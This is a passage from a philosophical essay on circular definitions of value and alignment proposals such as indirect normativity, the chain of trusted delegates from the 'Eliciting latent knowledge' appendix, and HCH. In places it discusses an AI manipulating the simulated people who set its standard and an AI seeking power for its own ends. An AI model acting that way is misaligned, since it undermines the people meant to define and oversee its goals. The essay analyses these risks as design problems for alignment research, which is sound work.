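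Pigden separates this objection from another of Moore's, which bears more directly on the design of a machine. If "good" means "X", then to call X things good is only to call them X, and that is no reason to pursue them. Russell and Lewis avoid this objection because they want to explain why thinking a thing good tends to move people towards it, rather than recommend anything. But if somebody asks the adviser's makers why it should pursue what Ruth would desire to desire, they can't reply that it is good, because by their definition that only means she would desire to desire it. They need a separate reason, such as that it is Ruth's life and her wishes should govern it, which is easy to accept for one person's privacy settings.

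### Ideal conditions without moral words

The definition can also be circular because of what "ideal" means. If ideal conditions are those in which people judge correctly what is good, then the definition amounts to this claim: a thing is good if and only if people would judge it good when they judge correctly. An equivalent claim is true of any subject and any judge, so the definition doesn't explain what makes something good.

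Crispin Wright, a critic of the analogy between value and colour, therefore requires that the ideal conditions be described independently, and not just as "whatever it takes to be right". Without such a description, an adviser told to predict what Ruth would judge under ideal conditions has no procedure to follow.

In 1952, Roderick Firth explained moral judgements by the reactions of an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Someone could check for most of these traits without settling any moral question. An observer is impartial, for example, if their reaction doesn't depend on which particular people are involved. Describing the observer as "unbiased" is riskier. When someone estimates the length of a table, bias is a tendency to miss the true length. If nothing is good independently of the procedure, there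 is no true answer for a biased observer to miss, and "unbiased" may mean only that the observer tends to agree with the person who wrote the definition.

Firth's description of the observer does not by itself answer the argument about pleasure. If the observer reacts by judging that an act is right, step 2 applies to the observer as it did to Ruth, and the definition is still circular. The reaction must also be described without moral words. Lewis has changed the attitude but still has to explain "ideal". Firth and Lewis have each repaired a different part of the definition, and a dispositional theory needs both repairs to avoid circularity altogether.

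A description that meets Wright's requirement can also give answers that hardly anyone will accept. Nothing in Firth's list guarantees that an informed, impartial and calm observer will dislike cruelty. Anyone who finds this alarming will be tempted to add that the observer must also be decent, and then the moral vocabulary is back. (Whether Firth's list is the right list, and who should decide that, belongs to the choice of a way of reflecting.)

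### Accepting the circle

David Wiggins and John McDowell accept the circle. On their view, we understand value partly through certain responses and those responses partly through value, and neither is more basic. An account that connects the two can explain something without reducing one to the other.

McDowell also distinguishes value from colour. A red thing causes certain experiences, whereas a valuable thing merits a favourable response. In his part of the symposium, Michael Smith discusses a case that shows why somebody might insist on "merits". The people who defended Leningrad against a German siege loved their city. If asked why they loved Leningrad rather than Berlin, they could have replied that they grew up there, and nobody would have wanted further justification. People who fight for liberty and justice usually do want more. They can wonder whether liberty deserves their devotion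 without doubting that they are devoted to it.

Lewis can translate some of this doubt into a question about what the person would desire to desire under better conditions. The dispute is over whether this translation preserves the person's original question. The word "merits" preserves it more plainly, but it is evaluative, and nobody could explain it to someone who had no concept of value.

Circularity can even make a definition more accurate. On one simple theory, a thing has value if there are reasons to favour it. The demon's threat gives Ruth a reason to favour the mud, so the theory seems to imply that the mud is valuable. Some philosophers add that the features that make the thing valuable must explain those reasons. This makes the definition circular, because it uses "valuable" to define "has value". But it also gives the right answer about the mud, since the threat is not one of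 the features that make mud valuable.

Defenders of the amended theory say that a definition can show how a concept relates to others, such as reasons and fittingness, even if they are all defined in terms of one another. Critics reply that we can't use the theory to work out what is good, because we have to see that the mud is worthless before we can tell whether the demon's threat is the right kind of reason to value it.

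### When a circle leaves a definition uninformative

In 1997 the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone distinguished two types of circularity. A definition is analytically circular if the word it defines appears in the explanation. It is inferentially circular if nobody can establish that the explanation applies without first establishing that the word does. He thought that an analytically circular definition could still be informative if it was not also inferentially circular.

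Two bad definitions of a cow, adapted from a pair that Burgess uses, show what makes a definition inferentially circular. The first says that a cow is whatever the farmer knows to be a cow. To confirm that Bessie is a cow, we must then confirm that the farmer knows she is, and nobody can know that unless it is true. We have to examine Bessie, just as we would without the definition. (The definition can still help us rule her out, since we might discover that the farmer doesn't even believe she is a cow.) The second says that a cow is whatever the farmer believes to be a cow, so we can simply ask the farmer. This definition is false, because farmers can make mistakes, but it is not inferentially circular, because the notion of belief, in Humberstone's terms, protects the word "cow" inside it.

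"Looks" works with "red" the way "believes" works with "cow", since we can find out whether a tomato looks red to Sam without first settling whether it is red. Burgess (2008), in *When is circularity in definitions benign?*, argues that the conditions under which such definitions are true are nonetheless inferentially circular, so the definitions fail Humberstone's test. But he thinks the test is too strict. When people call a tomato red, they rely on inferences that give them good grounds for saying so, even if those inferences don't guarantee that it is red. Dispositional definitions of colour pass this more relaxed standard.

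Burgess also distinguishes teaching a word to a newcomer from clarifying a concept that people already have. A definition can do either, and there is no reason to demand both. "Looks red to normal observers" won't teach "red" to someone who has never seen colours, but it does show them what they are missing. People who accept a circular account of value can argue similarly, since perhaps nobody learns what value is from a definition alone.

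The amended theory about reasons and value does less well on Humberstone's test, because establishing that a feature makes a thing valuable seems to require establishing that the thing is valuable. One defence is that a feature can count towards a thing's value without making it valuable. A critic may see that the contrast of blue and orange counts towards a painting's beauty and still find that the painting isn't beautiful. The critic has then assessed the feature before judging the whole painting. That may be enough to pass the test, but the critic must already be able to tell which features count.

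Defining good as what people would judge good avoids circularity surprisingly well. An observer can, at least in principle, find out what a fully informed Ruth would believe about pleasure without first settling whether pleasure is good. This is possible because the definition uses "good" only to describe what someone would believe, as in the earlier example of "cow".

Ruth herself can't use this protection. People usually find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. To learn whether she believes that pleasure is good, Ruth has to consider whether it is good. The definition is therefore uninformative for her while she is making up her mind, although it is informative for someone studying her.

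### Explaining a word and computing an answer

The post *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* describes a tenant who asks what the landlord means by a big dog. The landlord answers that a big dog is any dog that isn't small, and a small dog is any dog that isn't big. The tenant learns nothing, because the two definitions are equivalent and fit any way of dividing dogs into big and small.

The same post contrasts this with a method for sorting data into clusters. Each point belongs to the cluster it fits best, and each cluster takes its features from an average of its points. These definitions are also circular, but programs routinely use them by alternately computing each from the other. This works because the data points stay fixed while the clusters move. The method doesn't always give a single answer, but having a few possible answers is often tolerable, while having a continuous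 range of them is not.

Anyone who must compute what is good for Ruth needs facts to work from that they can establish without already knowing the answer. A definition can supply such facts without being reductive. The belief version keeps "good" on both sides, but an adviser could still use it by asking Ruth, or an accurate model of her, whether a setting is good for her and recording the reply. Similarly, a camera's makers could train it to pick out red things using examples that people had labelled "red", without having any theory of colour.

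That works only if Ruth bases her reply on something other than the definition. If the modelled Ruth answers every question by asking what she would believe under ideal conditions, her reasoning is circular, and the adviser will either get no reply or record whichever one came out first. The facts that could settle the matter are her reactions to particular things, her wants and her ordinary reasons, and the model must include them before anyone asks it about goodness.

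Recording Ruth's replies also works only if she keeps meaning the same thing by "good". If long reflection led her to use "good" to mean "efficient", the adviser would record her replies accurately but have the wrong answers. Lewis's definition avoids this risk because it refers to her desires, not her words. But someone then has to work out what she desires to desire from what she says and does, which is harder than recording a yes or a no.

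The kind of account that Wiggins and McDowell accept may explain value better than either of these, but it is much less useful to the adviser. Even if the adviser knows that good things merit approval, it can detect merit only by making its own evaluative judgements or borrowing somebody else's. If it borrowed Ruth's, it would be back to asking what she believes. Philosophers who want to understand the concept can reasonably accept this circularity, but the adviser still has to choose a setting.

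Burgess's relaxed standard helps the adviser somewhat, because under it the adviser could act on good grounds without being certain. With colour, though, we can also check for mistakes by carrying the tomato to the window, asking somebody else, or measuring the light it reflects. If Ruth's idealised verdict is what makes a setting good for her, there is no separate measurement of goodness to compare it with. The adviser can still check whether it predicted her verdict accurately. It can also look for signs that she was tired or misinformed, provided that its makers have said in advance that these count against a verdict.

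Suppose a landlord doesn't allow big dogs. He could define a big dog as one over twenty kilos. That isn't what "big" means, but a tenant would know whether she could bring her dog. If he instead defined a big dog as one too big for the flat, he would come closer to explaining why he cares about size, but she would have to ask him about each dog. That could work quite well if he looked at each dog before answering.

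## Removing the loop by reflecting in stages

The landlord never has to consult his own rule if he looks at each dog and forms his opinion before answering. Several alignment proposals try to order a person's reflection in the same way, by defining it in stages that each refer only to earlier stages.

Mathematicians often avoid this kind of loop by working in stages. The rule for factorials, n! = n × (n − 1)!, has the factorial sign on both sides, but it still gives an answer because each factorial depends on that of a smaller number, down to 1!, which is 1. So 4! is 4 × 3!, 3! is 3 × 2!, and 2! is 2 × 1!, which makes 4! equal to 24. Ruth's reflection can be divided into stages in a similar way. Today's Ruth approves a slightly later Ruth, who approves a slightly later one, and so on. This replaces the question of which way of reflecting she would choose after reflecting in that way.

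### A simulated person with a very long time to think

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. As far as he knew, it was the first such specification, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

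*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* outlines the construction, which needs a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment for the model to inhabit. The forum thread *formalizing value extrapolation*, in which Christiano discussed the proposal with its critics, adds some details. The model is whatever explanation of a set of brain scans a brute-force search finds. The environment gives the simulated person unlimited computing power. They would probably begin by creating a pleasant place to work and some company, such as copies of themselves or simulations of other people, and then consider what should happen in the world. At the end, the process outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number high.

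The program takes no input, so its text alone determines the number, just as the definition of a prime determines how many primes there are below 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Nobody has counted those primes, but mathematicians know that roughly one in 2,300 numbers in that range is prime. Similarly, the AI would only need sound expectations about the program's output, which it could form without running the program. If it could follow the reasoning people can follow, it would expect the simulated people to disapprove of torture, and it could avoid torture long before it knew their exact standard.

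The AI can sensibly aim to raise a number that is already settled, because the simulated people can study the AI's program and let their output depend on what it would do. Suppose they decide that action A is better than action B, and they output 1 if the program picks A and 0 if it picks B. The number never changes, but the AI's choice helps determine whether it is 1 or 0.

A loop can return here if the simulated people study the AI before they have settled their standard. The AI's behaviour may then affect which standard they adopt, and the AI would score well by leading them to an easy one. A participant in the thread thought this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another replied that the initial program should take no input and should not run the AI inside itself, at least until the people in it understand how to do so safely. They would then settle the standard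 before examining the AI's conduct, as a staged definition requires. But the simulated people can run any program they like, so they would have to keep to that order themselves.

Christiano's blog post *Indirect decision theory* suggests having the reflected person score actions rather than whole possible worlds. Worlds are vast, and evaluating one might take someone so much thought that they became a very different person. Actions are more familiar. The reflected person also needs to be only about as wise as the AI, because the AI cannot base its choice on consequences it cannot foresee. Scoring actions is therefore easier, so a staged procedure needs fewer stages to do it.

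### Why Christiano changed it

One participant in *formalizing value extrapolation* compared the 2012 scheme to building a city on the moon to work on global warming, and argued that people could just as well try to solve the problem here and now. The reply was that nobody has to build anything, since the AI only reasons about what the program would output.

Other objections concern the person inside. They start alone and have to create their own surroundings, so small early decisions could change all the later ones. They could become absorbed in pleasure. If they create a community, they must keep its values from drifting while also watching their own. Christiano himself pointed out that anyone with apparently infinite computers would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation, which might change their views about how much hypothetical people matter. Nothing in the program refers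 to its own result, but it begins by putting someone in circumstances no human has ever faced.

The thread also contains an argument that a goal can be precise and still give no guidance. A cryptographic hash is a short string that is easy to compute from data but infeasible to turn back into the data. Suppose the program contains only a hash of the brain scans and an instruction to search through all possible scans until one matches. The program still defines the same person and the same number. But an AI that cannot reverse the hash learns nothing about that person from the definition, so it cannot even infer that they would disapprove of torture.

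Nine years later Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to these debates, asked Christiano why he had replaced the scheme. Christiano's main reason was that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, a worry he credited to Wei Dai. A lesser reason was that hypothetical people very unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. He wanted a goal that depended on easy predictions about people and on predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway.

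### Ruth chooses tomorrow's Ruth

Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) is mainly about getting an AI to report what it knows. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond and can predict that the camera will show the diamond in place, even when a thief has tampered with the camera. In an appendix, they assume this problem is solved, so that the AI honestly answers any unambiguous question that a person can understand, and consider how to use those answers to choose actions.

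Christiano and colleagues have the person judge only what they can judge now and leave the rest to people they trust. Asking the AI how good an action's consequences are won't work, because the distant consequences may involve ideas that nobody has yet, such as those needed to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally.

Suppose Ruth's AI, M, is considering many actions, each leading to a different possible world. In one world M locks the door tonight, and in another it doesn't. Ruth asks M what happens to tomorrow's Ruth in each. If one has missed a meal and the other has eaten, she will probably prefer the one who has eaten. This is a local judgement because she is looking at how the day went, not at what her choice might lead to in a century.

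Ruth picks the person whose decisions she would most trust, H₁, from all the people in all the worlds that M is considering. Usually this will be a version of herself from the near future, but she can choose somebody wiser, or somebody else altogether if she is about to die. H₁ then picks H₂ from the same set of worlds. M has to predict this choice, because H₁ lives in a future that may never happen and so can't be asked. H₂ picks H₃ in the same way. After many steps the chain reaches a person called H_limit, and M takes the action that it predicts H_limit would like best.

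If H₀ is Ruth as she is today, the rule is

Hₜ₊₁ = the person whom Hₜ would most trust to decide.

H₃ depends on H₂, H₂ on H₁, and H₁ on Ruth. Unlike the reflected person in R = C(R(p)), nobody here has to choose the procedure that produced them. Somebody still has to set the rules of the chain.

The later people also know more than the earlier ones. Today's Ruth can have a view about things she doesn't understand by deferring to someone who will, much as a patient can reasonably prefer one surgeon to another without knowing any surgery.

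Christiano and colleagues present this as a rough sketch and list several complications. The world isn't deterministic, so each step would choose a probability distribution over people, and the procedure would need a way to combine their preferences. Each delegate should probably help choose between outcomes as well as between people, instead of leaving every choice of outcome to H_limit. AI systems could also help by debating which delegate deserves more trust.

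Complaints about M's earlier actions can also complicate the order of the steps. A delegate may wish that M had acted differently earlier, for example because M now has no way to get her food that night. Such complaints are meant to influence what M does now. The definition is still staged if a complaint counts only towards the final score of tonight's actions. But if it also changes who counts as H₁, an early step depends on a late one, which makes the definition circular again.

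### What the AI has to predict

M must predict how people would answer questions in circumstances that may never arise. A typical case is predicting how Ruth would answer next week if M did one thing now and another later. The authors are unsure whether it is reasonable to require this. They think it plausible only because any system that plans far ahead must consider such cases at least implicitly.

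M only has to keep people safe, gain resources and influence that could serve many purposes, and use them once people have worked out what they want. The authors do not expect it to predict the opinions of distant people in any detail. An AI that sought power for its own ends would face a similar task, since it would have to gain resources for future copies of itself, which would gain more for later copies. The authors hope that if M is as capable as that rival, it can also foresee that H_limit will be unhappy to find herself powerless. The only extra work is to understand what Ruth means by being safe and how she wants to change.

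The proposal depends on four stated assumptions:

- People are fairly easy to keep safe and reasonably happy while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- It is acceptable for AI systems mostly to wait until future people have worked out what is good, and meanwhile to do the basics by current moral views.
- The AI can reason about what people want and what future people will say, at least as well as the authors do in their report.
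- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can reason about their situation equally well.

Waiting is harmful if people are now doing something terrible without realising it, because M would let it continue until some delegate noticed. The assumption about reasonable people bears most on circularity. It has to come from outside the chain, because H_limit's approval could not establish it.

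Wei Dai doubted that the predictions would be easy, because each delegate's favourite successor may live in an unlikely world. If each delegate had a one-in-ten chance of existing given the one before, the tenth would have a chance of one in ten billion. An AI seeking power can concentrate on likely futures, so skill at gaining power would not guarantee accurate predictions about people in such an unlikely one. Christiano replied that he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who would actually exist, ideally indistinguishable from them. He was also wary of very alien people, because they would be hard to predict and might behave strangely. Restricting the delegates in this way makes the predictions easier, but Ruth would then be choosing the best of the likely delegates rather than the best of all possible ones.

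### Humans consulting HCH

As written, another of Christiano's proposals refers to itself, and so does its name, HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

Let F(m) be a machine that answers as Hugh would if he could consult machine m. An HCH machine is a fixed point of F, meaning any m for which m = F(m). The number of fixed points depends on how Hugh answers questions.

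Suppose Hugh has to add eight numbers. He sends four to one copy of himself and four to another, and each of them splits its four into two pairs and sends each pair to a further copy to add. The first two copies add the totals they get back, and Hugh adds their two results. After two rounds of splitting, every question is one that a copy can answer unaided, so exactly one output fits the definition. The definition is circular in form but harmless, like the recursive definition of the factorial. If Hugh and his copies instead pass every question on unchanged, nobody ever adds anything, and any answer fits the definition.

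A depth limit turns the definition into a series of stages. Let m₀ be Hugh with no machine, m₁ = F(m₀), m₂ = F(m₁), and so on up to mₙ. This process ends as long as each copy finishes its part. The table compares the two versions for three habits Hugh might have.

| What Hugh does | With a depth limit of n | With no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passes each question on unchanged | The lowest copy's unaided answer comes back | Every answer fits |
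| Splits a sum into smaller sums | The correct total, if n allows enough splitting | Only the correct total fits |
| Says the opposite of the machine's yes or no | Yes or no, depending on whether n is odd or even | No answer fits |

The last row shows that a depth limit can hide an unstable answer. With a limit of 100, the procedure gives a definite answer, but a limit of 101 would have reversed it. A chain of delegates has the same weakness. Christiano and colleagues say only that the chain should run for a long time, and if the delegates' views keep changing instead of settling, H_limit represents only the last person in the chain.

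A limited version can still be enormous. One reader asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had a day to think and could ask the level below ten questions. The tree would contain 1,111,111,111 people doing about three million years of work in total, although the Hugh at the top would experience a single day. Christiano guessed that it might get from no calculus to general relativity, but said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader pointed out that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

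The unlimited version may also have bad fixed points, such as the "virus", an answer that makes everyone who reads it give the same answer. When a reader raised this, Christiano replied that if the chain of questions never ends, HCH has a class of solutions, and someone has to rule out the bad ones. With a depth limit, a virus can't appear merely because it is consistent with itself, since one of the copies would have to think of it. But the ten-level tree has a billion copies at the bottom, and if each had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of thinking of a virus, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did. The virus could then spread to the top of the tree.

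Stopping at random is an alternative to a fixed depth. But if Hugh always asks ten questions and each has the same independent chance of going to a copy with no machine, the tree is certain to end only if that chance is at least nine in ten. Otherwise each copy with a machine leads on average to more than one other copy with a machine, and the tree may grow forever.

### Errors over a hundred steps

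Staging gives the chain a definite result, but small mistakes can still accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an independent 1% chance of introducing a mistake that is never corrected. The chance of avoiding any such mistake falls to about 50% after 69 steps and about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100. For a 95% chance of completing 100 steps without one, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 2,000 per step.

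Now suppose that later people can put things right. Let e be the chance that the chain is in error at some step, and let each later step have a 10% chance of repairing an existing error. At the next step the chance is

0.9e + 0.01(1 − e) = 0.01 + 0.89e.

The long-run value is the fixed point, 0.01 ÷ 0.11, or about 9%. This rule is a contraction, so the figure would be the same even if Ruth had started out thoroughly mistaken.

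However, the repair rate applies only to errors that later delegates can still recognise, and they won't recognise the loss of a value they no longer miss. The last column of the table gives each step a separate 0.1% chance of an error that no later delegate will recognise. All the rates are invented.

| Steps | At least one wrong turn, no repair | In error, with 10% repair | At least one unrecognisable error |
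|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 50 | 40% | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 9% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 9% | 63% |

Over a long chain, rare errors that nobody can recognise matter more than common errors that somebody eventually repairs. A longer chain gives people more time to learn, but it also gives the unrecognisable errors more chances to occur.

Independence is also a strong assumption, and the real outcome could be better or worse than it implies. If the 1% means that one person in a hundred has a blind spot and everyone else is reliable, then 99% of chains will be free of error however long they run. But a flaw that all people share would affect nearly every chain, and comparing the chains would not reveal it.

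Idealising subjectivists also need to explain what counts as an error, since they have no independent standard for judging H_limit's verdict. They could say that a step goes wrong when a delegate picks someone they would not have picked if they had known more about that person. This definition keeps the order intact because it refers only to the delegate making the choice.

### Comparison with ordinary life

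Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors at each step could make the process go badly wrong. They call this a "very reasonable and essentially inevitable risk", because people already run it. Everyone makes choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow, and anyone who hopes to reach good conclusions eventually relies on what they call the same "bucket brigade". The proposal adds an AI that finds out what people want at each step and acts on it, but people can be as cautious about how they change as they would be without AI.

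The comparison with ordinary life gives some idea of plausible error rates, if each day counts as one step in the chain. With a 1% daily chance of an uncorrected wrong turn, only about one person in forty would get through a year without one. For an even chance of getting through thirty years, the daily rate would have to be about 0.006%. Most people probably have better than a one-in-forty chance of getting through a year, so either they take wrong turns on far fewer than 1% of days or they correct most of them. But a lifetime is little evidence about a chain that runs for thousands of years. Societies have lasted that long, but people still disagree about how well they turned out.

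Ordinary life also differs from the proposal in how people choose. Ruth doesn't normally pick her favourite from a thousand possible versions of tomorrow's Ruth. Suppose that a thousand candidates are equally trustworthy, and that her errors in judging them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Her favourite will then seem, on average, about 3.2 units more trustworthy than it is, compared with about 0.6 if there are only two candidates. Considering more candidates therefore makes her more likely to pick one whose merits she has overestimated, even if nobody has tried to manipulate them. The authors mention the risk of "adverse selection" in a footnote and suggest that Ruth might sometimes prefer to delegate to a spread of people instead of a single favourite. That would help, and so would Christiano's preference for delegates who resemble the people who will actually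 exist.

The authors also argue that if future people can't work out what to do, there is little hope of a solution. Those people can build any tools today's people could build, including other kinds of AI, and they can learn over many generations. They can even hand the decision to a machine if they think that wise. This argument is a good reason not to reject the chain merely because it might fail, but it doesn't show that the proposal's particular steps, in which M searches for favourites, are as safe as the slower, less deliberate way people usually change.

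### Getting an answer from the last delegate

Even if every step goes well, M still has to learn what H_limit thinks about Ruth's door. Wei Dai pointed out that H_limit will almost certainly be thinking about her own life and problems. M could predict what a copy of her would say if somebody put it in a virtual room and explained Ruth's situation. But the copy would know it was not in the real world, which was one of the problems with the 2012 scheme.

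Christiano replied that ideally each person would only say what they wanted for their own future, much as they would instruct their own AI. M could then compare worlds by how well it could carry out those wishes. If M had failed to gain enough resources in one world, this would show up when it couldn't provide something the people there asked for. People would not have to judge anyone else's life or even know that M was making a comparison.

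He did not think a strict version of this could work. People may grow wiser and realise that something in their past was bad. But if they report it, M may choose a different action today, and then they will never exist. So someone mainly concerned with their own life has a reason to claim that all is well.

Christiano and colleagues also want someone who does not live in a world to evaluate it, so that M cannot raise the world's score by making its inhabitants easy to please. An outside judge has no life there to protect, but she must rely on M's description of the world, and her preferences may differ from the inhabitants'. If H_limit judges her own world, she knows more about it but has a strong interest in the result. Christiano said it was not clear how to handle this.

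## Who chooses the way of reflecting

In the chain of delegates, today's Ruth picks tomorrow's Ruth, but somebody else decided that she should pick one day ahead and rely on an AI's descriptions of the candidates. If the steps were weekly, or a friend described the candidates, the chain might end with a different person. If the verdict of the last person in the chain makes an action good for Ruth, then whoever sets the rules helps decide what is good for her.

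Idealising subjectivists can't choose R, the way of reflecting, by how often it gets the right answer, and they can't simply require it to leave Ruth's values unchanged. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, compares people with an imaginary robot whose goal, making paperclips, is stored in one part of its program. An engineer could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence, then check that this part hadn't changed. Humans have no such part, only a jumble of wants, habits and beliefs from which idealisation is meant to extract something as definite as the robot's goal.

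One of his examples shows why the choice matters. Suppose that Ruth gives away a tenth of her income, and that reading a certain novel usually turns people like her into egoists, who care only about their own good. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Before reading it, Ruth would regard the change as a kind of brainwashing. Afterwards, she would think she had discovered a more attractive way to live. Somebody has to decide whether R includes the novel, and Ruth's opinion of it depends on whether she has read it.

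One plausible rule excludes any influence that would have worked whatever its message. It would exclude a speaker who could talk Ruth into anything. It would also exclude growing up in a town, because most people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, though few would call that brainwashing. It would allow the novel, because a different story would not have had the same effect.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose R and finds problems with each. The adviser's makers could defend one procedure for everybody without relying on anyone's attitudes, follow Ruth's present attitudes towards reflection, or follow the attitudes she would have after reflecting.

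### One procedure for everybody

The strongest candidate for a universal procedure is full information. Under it, what is good for Ruth is what she would want if she knew everything relevant. Part of its appeal is that it corrects mistakes about means. Alfred learns that he has been trying to please a robot and stops, and someone about to drink a glass of petrol learns that it isn't gin. A deeper argument for it is that if the world contains no independent truths about value, a fully informed person has nothing left to learn from the world, so she has no reason to wait before deciding.

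But Harriet already knows the facts about her sadistic desire. Or suppose a man thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these views, and learning more facts probably won't help him decide which. Carlsmith suspects that idealising subjectivism is appealing partly because some people mistake it for the simpler task of correcting errors like Alfred's.

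Full information would also require a mind very unlike Ruth's. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This larger self's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which compute something his present self has no concept for, though the larger self warily compares it to happiness. If he created a world of happy puppies instead, the larger self would call this a ridiculous mistake. He would agree if he became that self, but this doesn't tell him whether to trust the process that would turn him into it. Hardly anyone thinks the owner of a sick dog should ask what the dog would want if it had the knowledge of a god. Someone who favours full information for people has to explain why people are different from dogs in this respect.

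Full information does not specify a complete procedure either. Ruth would have to learn the facts in some order, and path dependence could make the order matter. The makers would also have to choose whether she decides when calm or heated and, if many copies of her debate, how the copies vote. They could borrow standards from subjects where people can check the answers. For instance, simple theories have often done well in physics, so perhaps Ruth should prefer simple principles. But if simplicity helps in physics because the truth there is often simple, idealising subjectivists have no similar reason to want it in ethics. They would need another reason to value simplicity, and Ruth might not share it.

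### Enoch's watch and Sobel's ice cream

The philosopher David Enoch argued in his 2005 paper *Why Idealize?* that subjectivists have no good reason to idealise. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to keep their watch in working order, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the watch's condition wouldn't matter. Similarly, improving a person's judgement makes sense if they are trying to detect an independent truth about value. Subjectivists can't give this reason, because they think the person's attitudes create the truth about value.

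Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) sets out this argument as a dilemma and then defends subjectivism against it. According to Enoch, subjectivists have a natural reason to rely on people's actual desires, but those often give the wrong answer. For example, a woman may want to marry her school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Idealised desires do better, but if subjectivists idealise only to get better answers, they seem to be adjusting the theory to fit values they already believe in.

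Subjectivists can point out that people who are unsure whether something is good for them try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent truth to find. He allows that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value is in a better position. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, many leading subjectivists present their theories this way.

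Sobel's own answer uses the example of finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. An experimenter might have the taster cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. The experimenter can take these precautions without knowing in advance which flavour the taster should prefer. They give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and there is already a fact about what each one is like. Information about Ruth's options likewise gives her an accurate impression of them. If she wants something only because she misunderstands it, then in Sobel's sense her desire is not really for that thing as it is.

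He also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. Subjectivists tie a person's good to her desires so that it won't be alien to her. But people like Harriet feel alienated from desires they actually have, and people seldom feel alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. Travellers, for example, ask locals which restaurants are good without feeling that the answer threatens their identity.

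This is a good answer to Enoch about information, because it explains why information should count without assuming that anything is good independently of what people want. But it justifies only changes that give a person a more accurate view of their options. It doesn't explain why Ruth should also be consistent, or free of desires she dislikes, unless those conditions help her see her options more accurately. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

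The novel remains a hard case too. Ruth may learn from it what it is like to live without feeling responsible for strangers, which is a fact about one of her options. If she can learn this only by ceasing to care about strangers, the novel has changed what she cares about as well as informing her. A machine that produces bliss raises the same difficulty. She may be unable to know what the bliss is like without feeling it, and people who feel it regularly may come to value it above everything else because it rewards their brains so strongly. Sobel had raised a related problem in earlier work. Nobody could get an accurate impression of all their possible first kisses, because after the first few they could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anyone.

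### Rosati on the fully informed self

Larger choices make this problem worse. Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) considers choices between a religious life and a secular one, or between a life in the arts and one in business. Whichever life someone chooses will make them a different person with different values. Norlin's review of the paper (1995) explains the argument through a choice between sympathetic attention to others and resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. A fully informed self who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that it might have no personality left with which to prefer one.

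Rosati also doubts that a person's fully informed self would have any authority over the actual person. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed self would need empathy to grasp how much this hurts them. If the actual woman has no empathy, that self's wishes may leave her unmoved. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate wants one.

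Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the fully informed self is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He says that whether people would care about its wishes is an empirical question. He also points out that her objections don't apply to a milder proposal, in which the person knows only what she is capable of knowing. That proposal would avoid the galaxy-sized brain, but someone would still have to decide how much education and how many years to allow when working out what Ruth is capable of knowing.

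Rosati also objects that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may want to become a different sort of person. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds by counting a person's ideals among her motives. This helps if her ideals are clear and outweigh everything else. Otherwise, someone still has to decide how much they count against her other motives, as with Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadism.

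### Ruth's present view of reflection

The makers could let Ruth decide such things herself. If she trusts calm more than anger and likes to hear both sides, R could include a calm hour and a debate. CEV similarly refers to the people we wished we were.

But Ruth may not have one settled preference. Few people have an explicit plan for working out their values, and she might design a different debate depending on the weather or which book she had just read. If the makers ask which design she most endorses, her answer may vary for the same reasons. If she is torn between designs, she needs a procedure for choosing a procedure. A committee that can't agree on a voting method has the same problem if it is told to settle the matter by voting with the best method.

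As with Harriet, it is also unclear why Ruth's preferences about reflection should have so much power over her other preferences. She may want her values to be consistent, but consistency is only one of her values, so it needn't outweigh the others whenever they conflict. Even a careful reasoner might accept a new rule of inference that carried a tiny risk of contradiction if it led to much better decisions.

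Ruth could also be wrong about how to reflect. If her present preferences fix R, she can use R to correct all her opinions except her opinion of R. In practice, people criticise their methods by the results. If Ruth learned that her favourite way of reflecting would lead her to stop caring about her brother, she would probably start to doubt that method.

People also think that others choose bad methods. A man might prefer a way of reflecting that locks in his present beliefs before he can find out that some are false. His friends might say that he wouldn't prefer it if he thought more carefully, but then they would be relying on his reflected preferences instead of his present ones.

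### Procedures that approve of themselves

Letting Ruth's reflected preferences select R leads back to the equation R = C(R(p)), where C picks the way of reflecting that a person would choose. Nobody can work out R from this equation, but a designer could look for procedures that satisfy it, called self-ratifying procedures, and accept one. However, far too many procedures satisfy the equation for this to settle which one to accept.

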